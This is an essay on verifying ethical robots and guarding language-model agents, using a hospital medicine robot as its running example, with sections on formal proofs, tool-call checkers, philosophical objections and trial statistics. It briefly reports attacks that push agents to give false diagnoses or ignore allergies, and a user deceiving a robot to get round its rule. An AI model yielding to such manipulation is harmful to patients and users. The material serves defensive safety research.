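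With two tasks to choose from, the model had 1,192 states and the checks took 43, 48 and 52 seconds. With three tasks, the team stopped the checker after it had run for a week without finishing. The difference comes from the number of ways the tasks can compare. One task can be better than, worse than or equal to another on each of the three main measures, and the two can compare in two ways on each of two tie-breakers, so a rough count gives 3³ × 2² = 108 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 108³ combinations, or about 1.26 million.

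Many of those combinations are impossible. For example, if the first task is safer than the second and the second is safer than the third, the third cannot be safer than the first. When the team added the assumption that comparisons never run in a circle, the checker finished, after examining 1,708,076 states and taking 64 to 76 hours for each property. Without the assumption, it quickly found a counterexample to the property that the robot eventually chooses some task, because in a circle no task beats all the others and the module selects nothing.

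The team considered three tasks enough because the planner generates three. But these are added to the tasks already under consideration, and in the first rescue experiment the robot chose among five. Still, no rejected task can be safer for the human, however many tasks there are, because the module selects a task only if it beats each of the others in a comparison that begins with the human's safety.

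The paper's formulas for the First and Second Laws cannot both be correct as printed. The paper explains t₁ ≺ t₂ as "t₁ is preferable to t₂". With that meaning, the First Law formula forbids the robot from choosing the task that is safer for the human. Reversing the symbol corrects that formula but makes the one for the Second Law wrong. A correct program would have failed the printed version, so the checker presumably used the intended one, which the paper also gives in English. A hospital in this position should ask for the file that the checker used.

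### Before the night or before each action

The procedure of Bringsjord and colleagues calls for a proof each time the robot is about to act, whereas Bremner and colleagues verified the decision program before anyone relied on it. The two approaches differ in what they cost and in what they cover:

| | Verifying the whole program before use | Checking each action during use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Seconds to days, and again after a change to the program | A delay before every action |
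| Coverage | Every situation in the model, including ones that never arise | Only the actions that the robot proposes |
| If no proof arrives in time | The hospital simplifies the program or keeps the robot off the ward | The robot waits or calls someone while the patient waits too |

Running out of time during a check is much less serious before the robot starts work. The three-task check wasted a week of computer time, but ten minutes without an answer at the bedside could leave a patient in pain. Checking beforehand can also reveal permissible actions that later leave the robot unable to meet a patient's needs. Suppose the robot gives one patient the last dose in its drawer, which is permissible, and then has nothing for another patient whose dose is due an hour later. A check of each action on its own would allow the first delivery, but a model checker could follow the sequence of events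 that leads to the second patient's missed dose.

A check during use works from current facts and does not depend on how the robot came up with the action, so it can govern a program that is far too large to model check. A hospital can use both model checking and checks during use. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which a monitor checks for violations of the assumptions behind the earlier proof, so that the robot can react when it is in an unverified state.

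The hospital can also prove once that a small checking program is correct, then run it before each action instead of searching for a proof at the bedside. Most recent work on language models takes this approach.

### Actions proposed by language models

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a program that cancels a booking or updates a patient's record. Nobody can list all the states of a large language model, as we can with the 17 on the ward. But the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that verifies the program around the model, assuming the model might produce any output. This resembles giving an aircraft's agent every combination of labels.

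In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a checker between the model and its tools. They wrote the checker and its policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The checker allows a tool call only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no evidence is missing or malformed. Rules can refer to the past, for instance by requiring the agent to look up a record before changing it. The researchers proved that the checker's verdict matches the policy's formal meaning for every possible history. Lean verifies these proofs when the policy is built, so verifying them doesn't delay tool calls.

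They tested the checker on simulated customer service with five models from the Qwen family. Without it, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect in 1,390 conversations. The checker determines which calls count as forbidden, so none could take effect when it was on. The drop in completed tasks is more informative. The success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the checker only refused a call, and to 70.9% when it also returned the broken rule and a hint.

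A second set of tests, which included medical tasks, was less encouraging. The policy allowed agents to read records but not to change them. It cut the success rate of direct attacks, in which a user tries to make the agent misbehave, from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tasks, the policy blocked agents from registering patients, and they completed only 0.3% of the legitimate work. Some attacks, such as getting the agent to give a false diagnosis or ignore an allergy, still succeeded between 21% and 37% of the time, because the harm lay in what the agent wrote and the checker examines only tool calls. A ward robot checked this way could still give a nurse false information, even if it never released the wrong drug.

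*ActGov* (2026) describes a similar gate, which lets a tool run only when a check against the policy returns "allow". Such a gate can stop a robot from giving a dose that no one ordered, but it cannot make the robot record a dose afterwards. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) handles duties like this by verifying a plan before the agent acts. The language model writes the plan in a small formal language, with branches for what the agent may discover on the way. An automated verifier, Dafny, then checks that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path obeys the policy. If the check fails, the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times.

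If no attempt produces a fully verified plan, Soteria normally proceeds with the best partly verified one and relies on a monitor to block forbidden calls. It also has a strict mode that runs only fully verified plans, which would suit a robot that carries opioids. In one comparison, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the allowed attempts when the model could build them from verified parts, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of 50 airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% with the best alternative method. For one smaller model, Soteria cost about four times as much per task as an unguarded agent. On a set of long office tasks, Opus completed fewer with Soteria (18.6%) than with no guard (30.2%), but it broke rules in more than half of its unguarded successes.

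### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about software used to take a huge amount of work. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) cites the verification of seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took eleven person-years. A hospital could hardly have commissioned that much work for a medicine trolley, let alone repeated it after every update.

AI systems now do much of this work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the example of Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that formalises and proves long-standing problems without human help. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) reports that AI agents are rapidly getting better at proving that programs meet their specifications. Small questions can be settled quickly without a language model. Sankar and colleagues had Lean search for corrections to 252 refused calls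 with unsuitable details, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. It found and proved an acceptable version of 88, typically in two milliseconds.

Nobody has shown a comparable fall in the effort needed to state the right property. Language models do make it quicker to write a property down. In both LeanGuard and Soteria, a model drafted the formal rules and people corrected them, and for Soteria this took a few hours per set of tasks. But people were still needed, and they missed some errors at first. While auditing their results, He and colleagues found and fixed rules that were missing or that they had encoded wrongly. The proofs could not have revealed those errors, because a proof starts from the rules as written.

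It is also hard to measure how good a model's specifications are. Software can check whether a specification follows the grammar of the formal language, but *Beyond Type-checking* points out that passing this check does not establish that the specification captures what the user wanted. A stricter test requires the model to prove its specification equivalent to a reference version. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports very low success rates on such tests even for the best models, partly because the equivalence proofs are difficult. Better provers may remove that obstacle, but someone still has to write a correct reference version.

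There may be no agreed version of the ethical rules to check a program against. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what properties an ethical machine should have, given that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that collecting the values of the people affected is not enough to guarantee that the machine is correct.

A model checker can miss an error in even a simple ranking. In the aircraft study's brake-failure scenario, the text ranks damage to the aircraft itself lowest, at 1, and a collision with a manned aircraft highest, at 4. The printed program lists the same four concerns with the numbers reversed. This is probably a misprint, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But an agent using the printed numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and if an engineer took the property to be checked from the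 same list, a model checker would confirm that the agent had made the most ethical choice.

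## What a correct proof does not guarantee

Suppose the supplier of the ward robot delivers a proof that its program never releases a drug unless a doctor has ordered it and the patient has not refused it. A proof checker has accepted every step. The theorem is about symbols in a formal model, whereas the hospital is buying a machine on wheels. Six things must hold before the theorem tells the hospital what the machine will do, and any one of them can fail while the other five hold:

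1. **The proof contains no errors.** A bug in the supplier's proof software lets a faulty step through, and the robot releases a drug in a case that the theorem was supposed to exclude.
2. **The formal rules express the intended code.** The ethics committee decided that the robot may wake a patient once a night. An engineer wrote the rule for each drug instead of each patient, so the robot wakes a woman on five drugs five times.
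3. **The code is ethically right.** The committee ranked punctual doses above everything else, and the robot drives past a man who has fallen because a painkiller is due in the next room.
4. **The facts that the robot perceives are true.** At midnight a nurse moved a patient from bed 4 to bed 6 without updating the chart. The robot gives his tablets to the new patient in bed 4.
5. **The model fits the ward.** The model assumes that a nurse comes within five minutes of a call. During a cardiac arrest at the far end of the ward, nobody comes for forty.
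6. **The compiler and hardware behave as assumed.** (A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor.) A failing memory chip changes one binary digit of a stored dose, and 2 mg becomes 18 mg.

Better proof software makes errors in proofs rarer, and engineers can also prove theorems about compilers. But no theorem prover can establish that a patient is still in bed 4, or that the committee chose well. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about how much these gaps matter long before anyone tried to verify an ethical robot.

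### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was bound to fail because of how people come to believe proofs. Mathematicians rarely check a formal deduction line by line. They tell colleagues about a proof, the colleagues look for holes, referees read it, and other people restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. This process exposes errors, though it can take years. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's proof. Opinion moved towards the American result only when a third group also reached it.

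De Millo and his co-authors argued that program verifications get no such treatment because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of software into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer has to trust the message. They also predicted that the message would never appear for real software.

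That prediction was wrong. Engineers have since verified the core of an operating system and most of a compiler, and AI systems now write many such proofs. The worry about unread proofs also seems mostly mistaken. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, agrees in a 2019 message headed *Fetzer* that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable, but he doesn't think this is much to worry about. One good reason to agree with him is that a proof checker is a single program that many people can inspect and use on many proofs, so the social process can apply to the checker. If the two groups of topologists had written formal proofs of their contradictory results, a correct checker would have rejected at least one.

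Leslie Lamport, who wrote to the journal in 1979, also complains in his note on *Letter to the Editor* that the paper compared sensible engineering without any verification to a view of verification that only its most naive advocates held. He admits that there were quite a few such advocates.

Other parts of the paper have lasted better. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that requirements start out informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other cannot itself be formal. The rule about waking patients went wrong at this step. De Millo and colleagues added that a proof that a program matches its specification is useful only if the two have independent origins. If the robot's program fails the check and an engineer adjusts the specification until the proof goes through, the proof is poor evidence that either is right. The temptation to do this is greater when specifications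 are long and irregular. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and a hospital's drug rules, with their exceptions for age, kidney function and other medicines, are probably no tidier.

The paper also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who are sure that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so it fails badly when it does fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling errors while a program runs, because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A proof about the ward robot would make patients less safe if the hospital relied on it and stopped counting the drugs in the drawer each morning.

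### Programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). He was responding to the kind of claim that Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had made for it. *Can Programs Be Verified?*, a reading list compiled by William Rapaport, quotes several of Hoare's claims. In one, Hoare looks forward to a time when people have proved the program, compiler and hardware correct with mathematical certainty, and only the reliability of the electronics limits their confidence in the results.

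Fetzer replied that such claims rely on an ambiguity. An algorithm is a logical structure that mathematicians can prove theorems about, but a program in a computer's memory is part of a causal process that makes currents flow and, in a robot, motors turn. People can learn what such a process will do only from experience, and never with certainty. Fetzer therefore held that a generally applicable and completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

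Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports how three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, summarised the argument:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing a program's performance.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which a machine can.
3. So people have little to gain and much to lose by trying to guarantee the reliability of programs.

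Fetzer called this a reasonable summary, provided that the first line described what advocates of verification believed and not what he believed.

The logician Barwise accepted the limit on what anyone can prove but rejected the pessimistic conclusion. A theorem about a computer is about a mathematical model of the computer. Barwise called forgetting this the Fallacy of Identification, and he thought some verifiers had committed it. But engineers and scientists always reason about models. The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in a letter to Barwise's column that someone can predict a satellite's orbit very accurately without claiming to prove where the satellite will be. If the gap between model and world made verification pointless, it would make the rest of applied mathematics pointless too. Computers are also easier to model than most things, because people designed them and know how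 they work.

Dudley's letter pointed out that Barwise had left out the words "in any given environment" when he quoted Hoare's claim that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean the real surroundings of a computer or a mathematical model of them. If it means the real surroundings, Fetzer's objection defeats Hoare's claim, and if it means a model, the claim is true but only as useful as the model.

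Barwise was more worried about everything outside the computer. He wrote that many bugs in released software are situations or uses that nobody anticipated, rather than programming errors. A good model of a user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her desires, and whether she can handle a mouse quickly. Compared with that, he thought modelling the solar system was "a piece of cake". On a hospital ward at three in the morning, the users are in pain, half asleep or confused, and the processor is probably better understood than anything else there. Fetzer's argument is about the processor, so even if it is correct, it concerns one of the hospital's smaller problems.

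Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, reaches a similar view of the machine. He uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what the machine executes, and accuses Fetzer of arguing that because nobody can verify code, nobody can verify programs. He thinks the gap between the two is small in practice, because the tools that turn programs into code introduce very few errors and computers correct many of their own faults. But even a program has no definite meaning until someone decides which features of the machine matter. His example is a Java procedure that adds 1 to a whole number. Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, so the largest is 2³¹ − 1, and adding 1 to it gives −2³¹. Most verification tools let engineers reason about ordinary whole numbers instead. Strictly speaking this is incorrect, but few procedures are meant for numbers near the limit.

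A ward robot could reach the limit without anyone noticing. Suppose its program counts the milliseconds since it started and schedules a patient's next painkiller by adding four hours, or 14,400,000, to the time of the last dose. An engineer who reasons with ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, can prove that doses are always at least four hours apart. But the machine's count approaches 2³¹ after just under 25 days. If the robot gives a dose in the last four hours before that, the sum is too large to store and comes out as a large negative number. The count is already greater than that number, so the program treats the next dose as due immediately, and the one after it too. Trials would never reveal the fault if technicians restarted the robot every week. A proof would reveal it only if the engineer had used the same fixed-size integers as the machine.

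### Replies to Fetzer

Ladkin gave what he thought was a short refutation of Fetzer in another 2019 message, headed *Fetzer*. He argued that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that a specification can be true whatever happens, such as "the robot delivers the dose or it does not". One step of logic proves that a real program on real hardware satisfies that specification, so verification is possible.

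Ladkin (2014), in *Scalability of Formal Methods*, quotes a natural response from Patrick Graydon, who argued that nobody cares whether a program meets a specification that permits anything at all, so the example shows only that people are interested in a narrower class of specifications. Ladkin answered that a counterexample only has to show that a claim is false, and that a more obvious one does this better.

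Ladkin is right about counterexamples, but his own refutes less than he thought. It refutes the claim that nobody can ever prove a program correct. In the summary of his paper, Fetzer instead denies that there is a *generally applicable* method for guaranteeing performance, and one trivial case does not supply one. Ladkin's proof also uses no information about the machine, so it applies equally well to a robot with a flat battery. A proof cannot give the same certainty once the specification rules out some behaviour that a broken part could cause, as any specification worth having does. Ladkin himself drew a more useful lesson from his example, that correctness is a relation between a program and a specification. A supplier who calls a robot "verified" without stating the specification has therefore told the hospital almost nothing.

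Bringsjord defended verification in 2015 with a different argument, that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He granted that Fetzer had seen something important about the unreliability of physical causes, but compared him to someone who uses a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. One way to explain the comparison is that anyone who checks Fetzer's argument uses a brain, which is also a physical system and is less well understood than a computer. If dependence on physical causes made every check untrustworthy, the check of Fetzer's argument would be untrustworthy too.

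Understood this way, the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks a fallible check is worthless. But Fetzer can say that he is only very confident in his argument, and that verifiers should settle for the same confidence in their programs. The reply therefore does not refute his main claim, that verification is not *completely* reliable. It also creates a problem for the 2006 case against trials, because it implies that a check can deserve trust even though a physical fault might have spoiled it.

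Paulson gives the best reply to Fetzer. He thinks Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who claims that verification lets engineers abandon testing. Engineers still need to test, but it doesn't follow that verification is a waste of effort. Paulson also thinks testing alone is not enough. A short drive lets a motorist predict how a car will cope with a steep hill or a dirt road, but software can be like a car that drives beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. The robot whose clock overflows after 25 days has a similar hidden fault.

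### Where verified software still fails

The evidence from real systems supports Paulson. seL4, the operating-system core whose verification took eleven person-years, has proofs for all its functions, yet its developers go on testing it. Gerwin Klein told Paulson what they test, and each item has a likely counterpart on the ward:

| What the seL4 developers still test | What a hospital would test |
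|---|---|
| Code that the proof assumes to be correct | The start-up routine that loads the night's orders |
| Versions of the system outside the proof | The same software on a newer robot with two drawers |
| Whether verified functions do what people intended | Whether the program's "refused" matches what nurses mean by it |
| Speed and other properties that involve time | Whether a dose or an alert arrives within ten minutes |
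| Use together with other software | Whether orders arrive intact from the hospital's records |

The tests of verified functions are the most instructive. They are there in case the specification is not what people wanted, since nobody expects them to catch the program violating it.

CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, with a proof that the machine instructions it produces do what the original program specifies. Paulson mentions a study of C compilers in which researchers found bugs in CompCert, but in its unverified parts. He concludes that bugs do not seem to turn up in verified code. If that is right, proofs work very well for the parts of a system they cover, and the hospital should ask exactly which parts those are. Paulson notes that his colleague Avra Cohn published a critique in 1989 of claims that exaggerated how much of a system people had verified.

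Two systems built by leading experts are a small sample, though, and both had an advantage that an ethical robot lacks. C has a published standard for how its programs should behave, so the people who verified CompCert could check their specification against it. No such standard exists for how often a robot may remind a reluctant patient. The good record of verified code therefore gives the hospital reason to trust that the robot's program will match its specification, but it is little evidence that the specification describes good nursing.

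Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had expected this pattern and named two problems with proofs. The first is that people and proof software make mistakes, and an assessor who learns that a proof is wrong knows nothing about how often the program fails. They thought better techniques could greatly reduce such mistakes. The second problem, which they considered more fundamental, is that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality.

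Engineers in other fields allow for a mismatch by adding a margin. A bridge designer who is unsure how heavy traffic will be can make the bridge stronger than the calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini saw no good equivalent for software, because nobody can say in general what puts a program under stress or what a stronger program would be. A hospital can still build a margin around the software. If the night staff never stock the drawer with enough morphine to kill a patient, no single error in the program, even one nobody predicted, can release a lethal dose.

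### How much a robot must know to obey one rule

Perceived facts are a separate condition on the list because even perfect ethical reasoning gives bad results when it starts from false beliefs. Briggs tests this in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* with a very simple rule. A robot in a room with towers of coloured soda cans must not knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody who is away. Applying the rule is trivial, so if the robot breaks it, the robot's beliefs must be at fault.

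When the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. He then steers it until it faces the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, and it drives through the cans. Nobody had told it that driving into a tower knocks the tower down. The programmer can add that fact, but the red tower might also be hidden behind another tower, or another tower might topple onto it. If the robot can also throw things, there are many more cases. A robot that tries to work through every possible consequence may never act. Briggs connects this to what philosophers call the *frame problem*. In the version he takes from Daniel Dennett, this is the difficulty of getting a machine to consider the consequences that matter without working through all those that don't.

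The operator then lies to the robot, saying that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green, and the robot accepts this. The programmer's next version relies on its own sensors, so the operator tells it that the owner has given him the red tower. The version after that rejects claims from anyone who has ordered something unethical. It cannot be fooled but is useless, because a user who has honestly mixed up two towers can no longer explain the mistake.

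Briggs concludes that the robot has to work out whether the operator knows the rule, whether he realises that his order would break it, and whether he wants the order carried out anyway. Sometimes it can ask him. If it points out that going straight will knock over the red tower, an honest operator will apologise and change the order.

The rule against releasing drugs without an order is just as short and can be evaded with the same tricks. A visitor who cannot get the robot to hand over morphine might ask it to open its drawer for cleaning and then to turn round. He might also tell it that the doctor has just ordered the drug by phone. Doctors face a similar problem, and Briggs cites research on how they judge whether a patient asking for painkillers needs them, is mistaken or is lying. A proof that the robot never releases a drug when it *believes* there is no order could be correct even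 if these tricks worked. The verified aircraft software had the same limitation, since it could only choose the most ethical plan based on its beliefs.

Briggs's robots are imaginary, and he lets their operator try an unlimited number of tricks. A hospital can block most of these tricks by limiting the information the robot acts on. If the drawer opens only beside a patient whose wristband matches a signed order in the hospital's records, a visitor cannot open it by telling the robot about phone calls. He would have to deceive a doctor or steal a password instead. But the robot will also ignore a nurse who truthfully reports that the records are wrong, unless she has some other way to stop it. Language models now supply much of the everyday knowledge that Briggs's programmer had to add by hand, but a proof about the software around a model does not guarantee that the model's output is true.

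### Making the world part of the proof

Engineers can explicitly state their assumptions about the world as part of the theorem. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach that does this, called "guaranteed safe AI". It combines a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The model can include probabilities. For the ward robot, these might be how often nurses fail to answer a call and how often charts are out of date, and the theorem might put an upper limit on the chance of a wrong dose in one night.

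Listing the assumptions would help the hospital even if it never trusted the final number. The assumption that a nurse comes within five minutes is easy to miss when it exists only in an engineer's head, but a nurse who sees it in a list will object at once. But someone still has to show that the world model is accurate, and that model has to include the patients and staff, whom Barwise thought very hard to model. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whose argument Ladkin discusses, maintained that we have no theory of how a model relates to the real world. If he is right, no verifier can check that relation.

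An inaccurate world model can still be safe to rely on if it errs on the side of caution, but only for dangers that the modellers have thought of. If the robot is safe in a model where nurses take an hour to arrive, it will be safe on a ward where they take ten minutes, provided that their arriving sooner never makes matters worse. Cautious estimates do not help with a danger that is missing from the model, such as a confused patient who is wearing his neighbour's wristband. And the judgement that an hour is cautious enough comes from experience of how long nurses have taken before.

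### The inductive premises of a deductive argument

The same is true of every ordinary proof about a robot once someone uses it to draw a conclusion about a real ward. Written out, the hospital's reasoning might be:

Suppose the program releases a drug only if the records show that a doctor has ordered it for the patient whose wristband the robot has just scanned. Suppose also that the records are right, the scanner reads correctly, the patient at the bedside is wearing the right wristband, and the compiler and hardware carry out the program as written. Then the robot releases a drug only at the bedside of a patient for whom a doctor has ordered it.

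The argument is valid, but only its first premise is a theorem. The hospital believes that the scanner reads correctly because someone scanned thousands of wristbands and counted the mistakes. It trusts the processor because others of the same design have worked for years, and the wristbands because an audit last month found them all correct. Each time, it infers from past cases what to expect tonight. Paulson makes the same point about science in general. A theorem about the planets is a theorem about a model, and however accurate the model is today, "things could go rogue tomorrow", so proving the theorem does not solve Hume's problem of induction.

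So the deductive approach depends on induction too. Ten thousand correct scans don't rule out a misreading tonight, just as a perfect trial log doesn't rule out bad behaviour later. Anyone who trusts a robot because of the proof has already accepted that some inferences from past success are good enough to act on when a patient's safety is at stake.

The proof still helps the hospital. Without it, the hospital has to infer from trials that the whole robot will keep behaving well, even in combinations of circumstances the trials may never have included. The proof lets it rely instead on narrower claims that are often easier to test. A scanner, for example, does much the same thing hundreds of times a night, so a week's use provides a lot of evidence about it. A refusal, an overdue dose and an absent nurse may not coincide for months, but the proof covers that combination and every other one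 in the model.

Neither a theorem nor a count of past successes can settle whether the code is ethically right. Observers can record that the robot drove past a man on the floor to deliver a painkiller on time, but someone has to judge that it should have stopped.

An engineer can test every listed premise of a proof and still miss one that nobody wrote down. Trials of the whole robot on a working ward can reveal such a premise by accident. For example, if two patients swap beds, a robot that finds patients by bed number wakes the wrong one, which shows that the proof depended on patients staying in their assigned beds.

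## How much a run of successful trials can show

A hospital that relies on a proof still uses past successes to decide whether to trust the wristband scanner, while a hospital without a proof uses them to decide whether to trust the whole robot. It can calculate how much trust a run of successes justifies if three conditions hold: the trials are independent of each other, someone judges every outcome correctly, and the trials take place in the conditions in which the robot will work. We assume for now that all three hold.

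Suppose that on each of its 400 trial nights the ward robot made 25 decisions, such as whether to bring a dose, remind a patient or call a nurse. The overseers found nothing wrong with any of these 10,000 decisions.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the robot fails on any one trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a large p makes a flawless run unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a flawless run would happen only 5% of the time:

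> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For the ward robot, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If p were any higher, a record this good would occur less than 5% of the time, but this does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being lower.

Doctors know this as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. A surgeon with a higher limit isn't necessarily worse and may just have done fewer operations.

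For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the 3 becomes about 4.6. The last column of this table assumes one robot making 25 decisions a night.

| Limit on the failure probability | Flawless trials for 95% | Flawless trials for 99% | Time needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 12 nights |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 328 years |
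| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 328,000 years |

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) uses the figure of 4,603 in discussing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design required the software to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when it had to act. This modest target was acceptable because the reactor had other defences, including a simple shutdown system that used no software. If the probability of failure on each demand were exactly 1 in 1,000, the software would have slightly more than a 1% chance of surviving 4,602 demands (0.999⁴⁶⁰² ≈ 0.01001) and slightly less than a 1% chance of surviving 4,603. The electricity company had a simulator that could generate realistic emergencies, and the plan was to run 5,000 of them.

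### From a limit to a forecast

The hospital most wants to know how likely the robot is to get through the coming night or year without failing, and an upper limit does not provide that. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating a 99% limit of 1 in 1,000 as the actual failure probability. The remaining 1% of doubt covers every probability from just above 1 in 1,000 to certain failure.

They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which begins with a *prior*, a distribution that represents what someone believes about p before the trials. The uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n flawless trials, each value of p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, because that is how well it predicted the record. The chance that the next m trials are all flawless is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ using these weights:

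> ∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m is 1, this gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the expected probability of success on any one trial. Littlewood and Strigini used that formula to ask how much confidence a software company's past successes justify in its next product. If all eight of its earlier products met their targets, the ninth has a 9/10 chance of meeting its own.

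They derived a similar result for a system that runs continuously. After t₀ hours without a failure, and with no prior knowledge, the chance of running for t more hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A machine that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000.

Suppose the supplier installs 2,000 ward robots in hospitals that together make 50,000 decisions a day. At the 95% limit of 3 failures in 10,000 decisions, the fleet would average 15 failures a day. With the uniform prior, the chance that the fleet's first day is flawless is 10,001/60,001, or about 17%. By the same calculation, a single robot has a 99.8% chance of a flawless night and a 52% chance of a flawless year.

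The figure of 15 is a cautious limit, and the uniform prior gives an average of about five failures a day. If p were known to be exactly the value that produces five, the chance of a flawless day would be less than 1%, but the forecast is 17% because p may well be much lower. To be 95% sure of a flawless first day, the supplier would need about 950,000 flawless decisions, which would take one robot 104 years.

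The uniform prior is an odd description of ignorance, since it implies that an untested robot will probably fail half the time. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, which raises the chance of a flawless first day from 17% to 41%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such "noninformative" priors can support conflicting recommendations when no failures have occurred yet. It also warns that deliberately cautious figures can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a hospital that plans for 15 failures a day may reject a good robot and leave its patients waiting for pain relief.

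A better prior would use what people know about the robot, and a proof might supply some of that knowledge. But a strong conclusion from a short test needs a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who wants to conclude, after only 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the assessor has to believe before the test that this chance is 46%, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

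### One failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can show by testing that software fails as rarely as the most dangerous jobs require. They were considering failure probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion for flights of one to ten hours. Software with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

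Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program in an earlier experiment, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. This works well if the versions fail independently, but in an experiment with 27 versions, Knight and Leveson found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Robots programmed by different teams may well misread the same chart.

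They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and a simulated test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the 1 in a billion standard would take about 16 days. Flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second, cannot benefit from this, but a ward robot that makes 25 decisions a night might. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could simulate 3 million decisions in three and a half days, and 100 computers could simulate 3 billion in about five weeks.

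Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the testing equipment recognises failures now matter more. Other writers had cited their earlier work as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such limit, and that it would be "absurd" to claim that the same limit applied to all systems. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can feasibly collect about it and what they know about similar systems. They still thought that some requirements were far stricter than anyone could demonstrate.

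A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so researchers can estimate how likely it is to fail a trial as well as record whether it passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each of many queries, even when that probability was tiny. They converted each probability q to a score, −log(−log q), and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They then fitted a line to the ten highest scores to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

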